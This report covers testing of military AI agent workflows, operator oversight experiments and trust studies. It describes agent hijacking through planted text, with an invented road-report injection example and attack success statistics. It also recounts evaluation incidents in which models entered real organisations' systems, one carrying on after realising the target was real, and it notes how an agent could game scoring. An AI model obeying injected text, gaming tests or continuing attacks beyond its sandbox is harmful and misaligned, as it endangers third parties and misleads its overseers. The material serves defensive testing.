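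Using fewer agents deserves more attention than it usually gets. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often perform only minimally better than single agents on popular benchmarks. A test team could give one agent all three planning tasks and compare the results. If using several agents isn't clearly better, over enough tasks to rule out chance, the extra handovers are probably not worth testing. A single agent may still overlook the conflict, particularly in a long plan, so the code that compares the hours would be useful either way.

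When a supplier replaces the strike subagent, testing the new one alone does not show whether it works with the others. Richard and colleagues quote the principle that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The team could start with the saved library of planted errors and incompatible plans, concentrating on the handovers to and from the new subagent. The rest of the system still needs some test runs, because the orchestrator may misread the style in which the new subagent writes its plans.

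### Finding the cause of a failure

After the aircraft land at an empty airfield, investigators will want to know which agent was at fault. The log can show which agent sent each message and when but, as with the maritime agent's sources, not which one caused the failure. The labels from Cemri and colleagues don't single out one agent either, because at least three fit: the supply subagent withheld the hour, the strike subagent didn't ask for it, and the orchestrator didn't check.

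Investigators can learn more by changing one thing and running the workflow again. Suppose the conflict occurs in 30 of 100 unchanged runs. These are invented results for three possible repairs:

| Repair | Runs with the conflict, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| The supply report includes the hour | 3 |
| The strike subagent has to ask for the hour | 4 |
| Software compares the hours before the orchestrator finishes | 0 |

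The experiment shows that each repair would have prevented most of the conflicts in this configuration, so the failure has no single root cause. An engineer can choose the repair that is easiest to implement. Rerunning the workflow only once with each repair would have provided almost no evidence, because even the unchanged workflow succeeds 70% of the time.

Yu and colleagues try to separate the decline in performance that an agent causes from the decline it inherits from earlier agents. They score how much worse each agent did than in a reference run, subtract the part attributable to earlier agents, and repair the agent with the largest remainder. Giving that agent extra evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. The gain is relative to giving no agent extra evidence, so it doesn't prove that the method found the right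 agent.

None of these methods can establish responsibility, which depends on who allowed the orchestrator to combine the plans without a human check and who approved the result. Richard and colleagues see promise in handover records that show who granted authority to whom. In a coalition, those records may be spread across several national systems, and investigators may not be allowed to read them all.

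## Mystic Depot: a shared test harness, hostile inputs and containment

A test harness is a simulated environment together with the software that sets up a situation, runs the workflow, records the trajectory and scores the result. Testers need one to plant a wrong delivery hour 100 times, or to replay one night at sea with three different memories. If every programme builds its own harness, the results are hard to compare. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that the US department has no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses.

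On 11 March 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies to propose a shared test harness and benchmarks to run on it. They named the project Mystic Depot and intend to use the harness in many programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

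### What the government asked for

The examples in the second column are invented.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the resupply workflow |
|---|---|
| Test any vendor's AI system | The brigade compares three suppliers' models on the same 300 situations |
| Test agents as well as single answers | The harness records which database the stock subagent queried |
| Simulate stress and poor networks | Road reports stop arriving at the same point in every run |
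| Run adversarial tests automatically | Some reports contain text meant to mislead the agents |
| Compare people alone, AI alone and both together | Officers plan some convoys by hand, the workflow plans others, and they plan the rest jointly |
| Work on unclassified, secret and top secret networks | The test runs where the real stock data are |

The three-way comparison is the most ambitious item. A workflow that plans well on its own can still make a headquarters perform worse if officers stop checking its plans. The harness can't simulate those officers, but the Air Force has run experiments with real officers.

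As of early December 2026, no contract award or test result for Mystic Depot appears to be public, so outsiders can judge its design but not whether it works. Companies had to respond by 24 March, but that deadline only closed the call for ideas. DIU describes its notices as broader problem statements than ordinary solicitations, so the responses may have varied widely. The government may since have chosen a company without announcing it, or dropped the project.

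### One test, from set-up to score

In an invented run, the harness tests whether the resupply workflow notices an old stock report:

1. The harness loads the test article, including its starting memory.
2. It starts simulated copies of the stock database, the route service and the messaging system. Depot B's report in the database is four days old.
3. It sends the workflow the request that an officer would type.
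4. It answers each tool call from the simulated systems and records it. Three minutes in, it cuts the link to the route service for 90 seconds.
5. It ends the run when the workflow delivers a plan, tries a forbidden action or reaches ten minutes.
6. Scoring software looks for a warning about the old report, checks which depot the plan relies on, and searches the log for messages sent without approval.
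7. The harness saves the record and wipes everything, including the workflow's memory.

This sequence uses most of the parts that DIU listed: an interface to the model, an engine that executes the run, a scoring system and a reporting layer. DIU also wants the harness to take in and evaluate new models automatically, which would help a department that aims to deploy them within 30 days.

Step 1 makes it hard to compare suppliers fairly. DIU demands "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News. To treat suppliers equally, the harness could run every model in the same agent software. But Emde and colleagues found that scores can depend heavily on that software, so a model could do badly in the harness and well in its supplier's own product. If each supplier brings its own software instead, the brigade tests what it would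 buy but can't tell whether the model or the software caused a difference in scores. Running a sample of the tasks both ways would at least show how much the choice of software changes the scores.

### Benchmarks that are hard to game and close to the mission

A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. DIU wants both the tasks and a method for writing benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, the winning company would have to identify which capabilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, build realistic scenarios and make the results hard to game.

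Gaming can be accidental, because public tasks may end up in a model's training data, and the model then does better on the test than on the job. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, said that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that governments need tests that are new to the models. The advice is good, though his company profits from it. To address the same concern, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on data withheld from their developers, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

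A benchmark is harder to keep secret when the model runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier receives every test question the first time the harness sends it. The government can run the model on a closed network or forbid the supplier to keep the questions. Even then, a supplier that submits 50 versions and gets a score for each can gradually tune its product to the test without reading the questions. Limiting submissions and replacing some of the tasks each time would help.

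Agents can also exploit the scoring, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the resupply example, a workflow could pass the first check in step 6 by attaching a warning about old reports to every plan. The testers would catch this only if they also ran it with fresh reports and counted false warnings.

A secret benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Five hundred confidential questions about logistics doctrine would reveal little about whether an agent checks the date on a stock report. Testers can best assess a benchmark by comparing its results with performance in an exercise. If the workflow with the highest score produces the worst convoy plans in the exercise, testers should stop using the score to choose workflows.

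According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks must also distinguish levels of performance and include baselines from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A test on which every model scores 98% can't help anyone choose between them. The government can keep a copy of an open model and run it again in two years. Because the model will be the same, a higher score would mean that the benchmark or the harness had changed.

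### When an agent takes a document for an order

An old stock report misleads an agent about the world. A hostile document can also give it instructions.

In an invented example, the resupply workflow reads road reports from a civilian contractor. An enemy with access to the contractor's mailbox adds a sentence to one report telling any AI system that reads it to leave the eastern road out of its plans. The route subagent was only supposed to extract road conditions, but it follows the instruction, and the officer gets a plan that looks complete but never mentions the eastern road.

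The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* says it is possible because agents built on language models generally receive their developer's trusted instructions and outside documents in one combined input, with no clear separation between them. Older software has the same weakness when it fails to separate commands from data. FedScoop reported that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

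The enemy in this example only needs to get text into something the workflow reads, and never touches the workflow itself. A chain of agents may increase the risk, because the orchestrator receives the contractor's instruction in a summary from its own subagent and has less reason to flag it.

### The January 2025 evaluation

CAISI published an early and still useful evaluation of hijacking in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a free test framework with four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The travel setting described in UK AISI's *AgentDojo* has 20 user tasks and 7 malicious ones, so using every possible pair would give 140 scenarios.

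The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted known attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks aimed at this model, and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were developed using only office tasks.

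Both measurements used the same model, so a test team that had stopped at 11% would have reported a figure that depended more on the age of its attacks than on the strength of its agent.

CAISI also repeated the attacks, because an agent that resists once may not resist the next time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.43²⁵). The average was only 80%, so the agent must have resisted some tasks far more consistently than others. CAISI reported the tasks separately for this reason and because they differed so much in harm. One had the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another had it steal and delete the user's largest files.

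### The newest comparable results

The model in that evaluation is now very old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest large set of results, from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

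In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful step and its final message gave no sign of it. Software checked the step, and an AI judge assessed the message. All 13 models failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37.

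CAISI's 81% is the success rate of its best attack, while the competition's 0.5% is an average over every attempt, including beginners' first guesses, so the difference doesn't show progress. The researchers also retried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, and these worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on the weakest model. Attacks that had already broken a Claude or GPT model worked on it again at least half the time, so an enemy who finds one good attack may be able to rely on it.

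The competition rules made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in war, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But each attack had only one turn, and a patient enemy could send a series of messages. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. Most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made some of them easier to hijack.

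Across models, scores on a hard science test had only a weak, statistically insignificant link with resistance to hijacking, so a brigade can't assume that a more capable replacement model is also harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on a less resistant model rarely worked on a more resistant one. A second supplier therefore gives less protection than it might seem, since an enemy who can hijack the more resistant model can probably hijack the backup too.

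CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. Some developers now buy such tests before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists hijacking tests by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

### What a tester should count

A single attack success rate leaves out a lot of information. In the table below, testers run two invented versions of the resupply workflow 200 times with hostile text in a report and 200 times without. Version B has a filter that discards any report it finds suspicious.

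| What testers count | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the step that the attacker wanted | 24 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| The step did harm, such as sending a simulated convoy down a dangerous road | 10 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| The officer or a monitor noticed the attack | 15 of the 24 | 1 of the 6 |
| The workflow still delivered a good plan, despite the hostile text | 150 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
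| The workflow delivered a good plan when there was no hostile text | 188 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

Attacks succeed a quarter as often against B as against A, but B only halves the harm. Almost nobody notices the attacks that get past the filter, although six cases are too few for a firm rate. B also loses 38 good plans in 200 ordinary runs. An enemy who only wants to slow the brigade down would prefer to face B, because hostile text makes it lose 60 good plans, compared with 38 for A.

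The competition's results depend heavily on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful step in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, hence the headline figure of 8.5%. The same arithmetic puts harmful steps at about 2% for Opus 4.5. These harmful-step rates are the relevant figures for testing whether the convoy would go the wrong way. Testing whether the officer would find out also requires the share that stayed hidden, but in the competition only an AI judge assessed the messages, not a real user.

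The sample sizes for flawless runs don't apply to hostile inputs. If the workflow resists 299 attacks, the testers can't claim 99% reliability against an enemy, because the enemy will look for an attack that works rather than pick at random from the testers' list. Even if each attempt had only a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000.

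This limits what the automatic adversarial tests in Mystic Depot could show. A stored library of attacks takes little effort to run after every update and allows a fair comparison between versions, but it can't show how a new version would do against someone who has studied it. To test that, the team needs skilled people who write new attacks for each new model and try them on situations they haven't practised on.

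Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist hostile inputs isn't enough, and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. In the resupply workflow, the subagent that reads the contractor's reports could be limited to filling in a road name and a status. It might still report the eastern road as closed, but it couldn't send a message or change an order.

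### Keeping the agent inside the test

A tester who plants hostile instructions is trying to make an agent misbehave. In the invented run, every tool call went to a simulated system. If one tool had still been connected to the live messaging system, the test could have put real drivers on the road.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment had left a connection open, so the models didn't need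 to break out.

The models were instructed to attack a fictional target, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One realised that its target was real and carried on. Another correctly concluded that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, and a range shouldn't rely on the agent to notice when it has left the exercise.

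Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. It has since promised to monitor evaluation records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It also discussed an independent review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training, though in a summary written by an AI system.

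Occasional spot checks wouldn't have been enough. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April, more than two months before the review, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. An automatic alarm on any outside connection could have caught the problem during the first run.

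### A checklist for a military range

The US Department of War already has a binding manual that could help, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). It took effect on 25 February and applies to all the department's systems, including early prototypes, so it should cover the resupply workflow, even though the manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI. The cyber manual calls for testers who are independent of the developers, simulated attacks over disrupted and low-bandwidth networks, and measurements of how well a system can prevent, detect, contain and recover from the loss of critical functions.

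These rules are about the system under test. The 2026 incidents suggest that the range itself should meet similar ones:

| Item | What the range needs | How to check it before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can reach only simulated systems | From inside the test environment, try to contact a harmless outside address and confirm that the attempt fails |
| Credentials | Accounts and passwords work only on the range and expire after the test | Ask the owners of live systems to confirm that they would reject them |
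| Monitoring | A log and an alarm that the agent can't alter watch all connections and tool calls | Make a forbidden connection on purpose and time the alarm |
| Stop authority | A named person on every shift can end any run without asking permission | Rehearse a stop and look for processes that continue |
| Independent check | Someone who didn't build the environment compares it with a written list of everything it connects to | Give that person the power to postpone the test |

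The independent check matters most when two organisations share the work, since each may assume that the other has closed the connection. The range and its vendor should sign the same list, and somebody should repeat the check after every change to the environment.

Testers have to stop a run by cutting its connections and ending its processes, because asking the agent to stop relies on the system that may have gone wrong. On a live-fire range, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire, and the same rule would suit an agent test. A false alarm wastes a few hours of testing, which is much less serious than sending a fuel order to a real depot.

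Testers should also tell the agent exactly which systems are in scope, because Anthropic thinks a clearer prompt might have prevented its incidents. They need a list of people to call, including the owners of neighbouring networks, if something gets out of the test environment.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because the agent works only with copies of its sources that testers prepared. Anthropic says its field needs a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk. For a military team, the sensible order is to test with copies first, then connect live sources that the agent can read but not change. Even read-only access carries some risk, because a query to an outside website can reveal what a headquarters is planning.

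### When an AI tool writes the tests

Writing hundreds of test scenarios by hand is slow, and companies have begun to offer AI tools that do it. The International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA) listed a prototype from the consulting firm Booz Allen on the 18 March 2026 agenda of its *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*. According to the agenda, the tool reads documents about the mission and the system under test, then drafts test scenarios, a table of runs and the overall test plan. It can also send its designs to another company's simulation software as scripts that run automatically.

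The agenda describes the tool's purpose and gives no results. If the tool works, it would make the advice to prefer new scenarios over repeats much easier to follow. But 1,000 generated scenarios may all share one mistaken assumption. For example, if the mission documents describe both depots as reporting every day, the tool may never write a scenario with a four-day-old report, and the workflow will pass all 1,000.

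Test teams can check such a tool by planting known faults. They could take ten faults from earlier versions of the resupply workflow, put them back one at a time, and count how many the generated scenarios reveal. If logistics officers' scenarios reveal eight and the tool's reveal five, the tool isn't ready to replace the officers, though it might still find a fault they missed. The team should also recalculate which combinations the table of runs covers, compare them with the coverage claimed, and have officers work out the correct answers to a random sample of scenarios without seeing the tool's answers.

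A tool built on the same model as the workflow deserves extra suspicion, because it could make the same mistake as the workflow and score it as correct. Its scripts need the same containment as the agent, because a generated script containing a live address could reach a real system before anyone has read the script.

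## Air Force decision experiments: whether operators catch the system's errors

Testing whether officers notice a bad plan requires real officers. The US Air Force has had officers use AI planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In a typical sprint, companies and Air Force programmers have about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, and the organisers compare the results achieved with the tools to those of people working unaided.

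### What the Air Force reported

The first sprint was about deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from striking a target to resupplying a unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes how US and Canadian air battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was "on par" with theirs. But the crews had already practised before they got the software, which probably explains some of the gain. Having half of them use the software first would have controlled for this practice effect.

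In the second sprint, in summer 2025, crews and software matched weapons to targets. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were again as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid. By one estimate, changing one algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

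Robert Claude, a general on the team that leads the sprints, was more critical. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans wouldn't work. The errors were subtle; in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day.

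Both descriptions of the second sprint can be true. If software makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, someone would have to find the 1,800 that weren't.

Even the size of the speed-up is unclear. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster per problem, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the speed-up at 16 times, according to ExecutiveGov. The two officers were presumably measuring different things, but nobody has published definitions of their measures.

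The third sprint, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Seven teams built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid, and that tools could generate plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

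That comparison favours the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress, giving them one hour for problems outside their normal training and about 20 pages of new material to remember. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% figure had reformatted all the data and text so that its tool could read them. The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical human performance, instead of comparing best with best or average with average. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

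Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in the third sprint, but this doesn't rule out the kind of error Claude described, because the software can propose an infrared weapon under cloud without inventing any facts. The third sprint was also a weak test for that error, because the simulation didn't fully include weather and the organisers had to add effects such as airfield closures by hand.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) is the latest account. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and software compared the crew's baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools. The Air Force's lead researcher concluded that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity, but the Air Force gave no performance figures.

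### Who judged the plans, and whether agents made them

The Air Force hasn't said who decided which plans were viable, what standard they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who has spent months promoting the tools may rate their output more generously. Officers from outside the programme could judge the plans without being told their source.

The number of plans is also missing. If 97% means 29 viable plans out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload data in the second sprint, but the public account gives no figures for it.

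The public results can't show whether operators catch the system's errors. Their most important omission is how often operators approved a bad machine-made plan. The 97% figure describes the software's own output, so it would be the same whether crews caught every bad plan or approved them all.

It's also doubtful that the sprints tested agent workflows. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first sprint's tools as agents that take the initiative. Defense and Munitions carries a similar claim from Raft, which says its platforms processed simulated radar, chat and voice feeds, identified threats and assigned aircraft under human oversight. That sounds fairly close to a workflow, but Raft sells the platforms. The Air Force mostly calls the tools "microservices", and its accounts don't describe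 agents that choose sources, keep memory or delegate to subagents. In the 2026 sprint, "orchestrator" meant a government-owned interface for plugging in competing applications, which may not divide up tasks. The sprints are therefore better evidence about AI planning aids than about chains of agents.

### What an operator needs in order to supervise

Suppose an officer receives ten strike options, and option four uses an infrared weapon against a target under thick cloud. She can stop it only if four things are in place:

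- **An accurate picture.** She knows it's cloudy, and she knows the software doesn't always consider cloud.
- **Authority.** She can reject the option without asking a superior who wants a strike within the hour.
- **Time.** She can check the forecast before the aircraft has to leave.
- **A manageable load.** She isn't also dealing with five other problems.

If any of the four is missing, she may approve the option even though she is present, qualified and formally in charge. The department would need evidence on all of them to support its promise that commanders will make every decision in Agent Network.

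Agents make most of these conditions harder to meet because, as Richard and colleagues argue, they are hard to follow, leave less time to intervene and add to the operator's workload. An operator's understanding of the system can also go out of date. If a new model handles cloud correctly but sometimes overlooks fuel, an officer who has learned to check the weather will be looking for the wrong fault.

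How a headquarters divides work between people and computers also matters. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a person "in the loop" as taking part in forming a decision, and a person "on the loop" as making the final decision after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. Working "on the loop" is faster, but the person may never learn what the computer left out.

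Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours starting with narrow uses, because in those operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. His argument, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, fits the cloud example. A weapons officer can check one pairing of weapon and target against experience much more easily than a plan that combines jamming, satellites, tankers and 40 aircraft.

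### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias means relying on automation more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that deserves more weight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

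Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of mistake. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training was the cause. Only 45% of invited cadets took part, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants were not tired or under fire.

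The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found too little trust in AI. It used a replica of an AI system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), added that a strike was more likely to be approved if intelligence officers, rather than the AI system, had supplied the information.

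Both results count against the common assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a computer tells them. But preferring a human source doesn't make someone good at spotting a wrong target. An officer who distrusts the algorithm when it is wrong makes the right decision, but perhaps for a poor reason. Similarly, a display that makes officers more willing to approve strikes is useful only if those strikes are the right ones.

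In an Australian Army Research Centre pilot, participants faced moral decisions in realistic simulations. The researchers concluded that people may sometimes give an AI tool's information no weight, but called for more research before generalising. A team could be wrong to assume that officers will always consider the tool's advice.

Studies of people checking agents are mostly civilian, and they give more reason to worry about missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced output with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, so they could distinguish between feeling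 in control, behaving carefully and catching the defect.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three civilian studies of people checking the steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display, which listed and summarised the steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A headquarters that judged the new display by speed and confidence could wrongly conclude that it helped operators catch more errors.

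It's hard to say how far these results apply to military staffs. An officer with 15 years' experience may notice things that a volunteer wouldn't, but she also has less time and sleeps worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A test team can partly avoid this problem by using its own officers, its own workflow and faults that have actually occurred.

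### Planting errors to measure reliance

The direct way to measure calibrated reliance is to give officers a mixture of sound and wrong proposals, without telling them which are which:

1. Experts collect 200 proposals from real runs of the workflow, confirm that they are sound, and put a realistic fault into 20 of them.
2. For each fault, they write down where an officer could find it. Faults that nobody could detect from the available information go into a separate count.
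3. Officers learn that the system can make mistakes, but not how many to expect. Some see the sound version of a scenario and others see the faulty one, so that an easy scenario doesn't distort the result.
4. They work at the pace of an ordinary watch, with the usual interruptions.
5. Software records each decision, how long it took and which sources the officer opened. The officer gives a reason for every rejection, because rejecting a plan with the wrong weapon on the grounds that the route looks odd is partly luck.

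Here are invented results for two officers who see the same mix. Both also fill in a questionnaire on how much they trust the system.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved, out of 180 | 178 | 150 |
| Wrong proposals approved, out of 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Overall approval rate | 95% | 76.5% |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 186 | 167 |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

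Officer A approved 60% of the wrong proposals. Her overall approval rate of 95% still looks healthy because 90% of all the proposals were sound. Someone who approved everything without reading would make 180 correct decisions, only six fewer than she did.

Officer B makes fewer correct decisions than someone who approves everything, but he may still be the better supervisor. Compared with A, he stops nine more wrong proposals and rejects 28 more sound ones. If approving a wrong proposal does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one (28/9), B's caution prevents more harm than it causes. That is clearly the case for a strike near a hospital, but A's habits are probably fine for moving spare tyres between depots. The test team needs to report both kinds of error and let the commander weigh them.

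Twenty planted errors are too few to measure Officer A's miss rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. One officer also can't represent a whole headquarters. Testing 20 officers would give a much better picture and show whether the misses come from everyone or from a few people on the night watch.

The system's error rate also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial in which 10% of proposals are wrong may therefore make officers look more alert than they would be with a system that is wrong 1% of the time. At a 1% error rate, a test with 20 errors would require 2,000 proposals, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each. Twenty officers could each review 100 proposals containing one error in a little over three hours.

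Besides planting wrong proposals, testers should remove the best option from a list or suppress a warning, and see whether an officer asks for what is missing. Officers need to be tested on this because automatic blocking rules can't catch omissions.

Testers can also insert faults in the middle of a run. In a civilian study, *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants watched a simulated agent shop for groceries, edit images or cook in a video game, and identified its errors at checkpoints. A military version could pause the workflow after it has chosen its sources and ask the officer whether to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. Running the trial with and without the pause would show how much the pause affects a particular staff's ability to catch them.

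### What a trust questionnaire measures

Officers A and B give the same trust rating, although one approves four times as many wrong proposals as the other. A questionnaire records the attitudes people report, and an approval rate records how often they accept the system's output. Only their decisions on proposals with known answers show whether they accept the right ones.

Henley writes that trust in AI "steadily increased" as operators used the tools in the third sprint, and quotes a lieutenant whose trust grew even though she considered some outputs only "80% solutions". Her trust may have been well calibrated, because she treated those outputs as a starting point for her own work. Another operator could have reported the same growing trust and stopped checking the outputs. Telling the two apart would require planting errors and seeing whether each operator caught them.

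Questionnaires can still help predict whether officers will choose to use a tool at all, and they can reveal mistaken beliefs, such as that the software always checks the weather. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A few questions beforehand might have revealed that fear.

It is more informative to ask officers after every decision how sure they are. If an officer says she is 90% sure on 50 decisions, about 45 of them should be right. If only 30 are, she is overconfident, which a general question about trust would not reveal.

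### A thousand targets in a day

At the start of the 2026 Iran campaign, US Central Command used the Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. One person reviewing all of them without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people on duty at all times, which would take 30 people in eight-hour shifts, could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, or seven if two people had to check every target independently.

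These numbers don't show how the targets were reviewed or how carefully. Planners may have examined many of them months earlier, and a commander may not have approved every target on a prioritised list for a strike. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what else the public would need to know: how many reviewers there were, what each had to check, and how much of the checking happened before the campaign.

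Reviewers can also have less time per target than the daily average when many targets arrive at once. If half of the 1,000 targets arrived within four hours, ten reviewers would have just under five minutes for each during that period. A test that spreads proposals evenly over a day would not measure how well reviewers catch errors at that pace.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that the opportunity for deliberation shrinks when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. This seems right if the number of reviewers stays the same. A headquarters could add reviewers as proposals increase, but AI also makes it tempting to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Such efficiency gains could also leave far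 fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Whether AI frees time for review

AI could also do the sorting and calculating, giving officers more time to consider whether a strike is lawful and worthwhile. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this as the outcome "in a perfect world", and also discusses automation bias.

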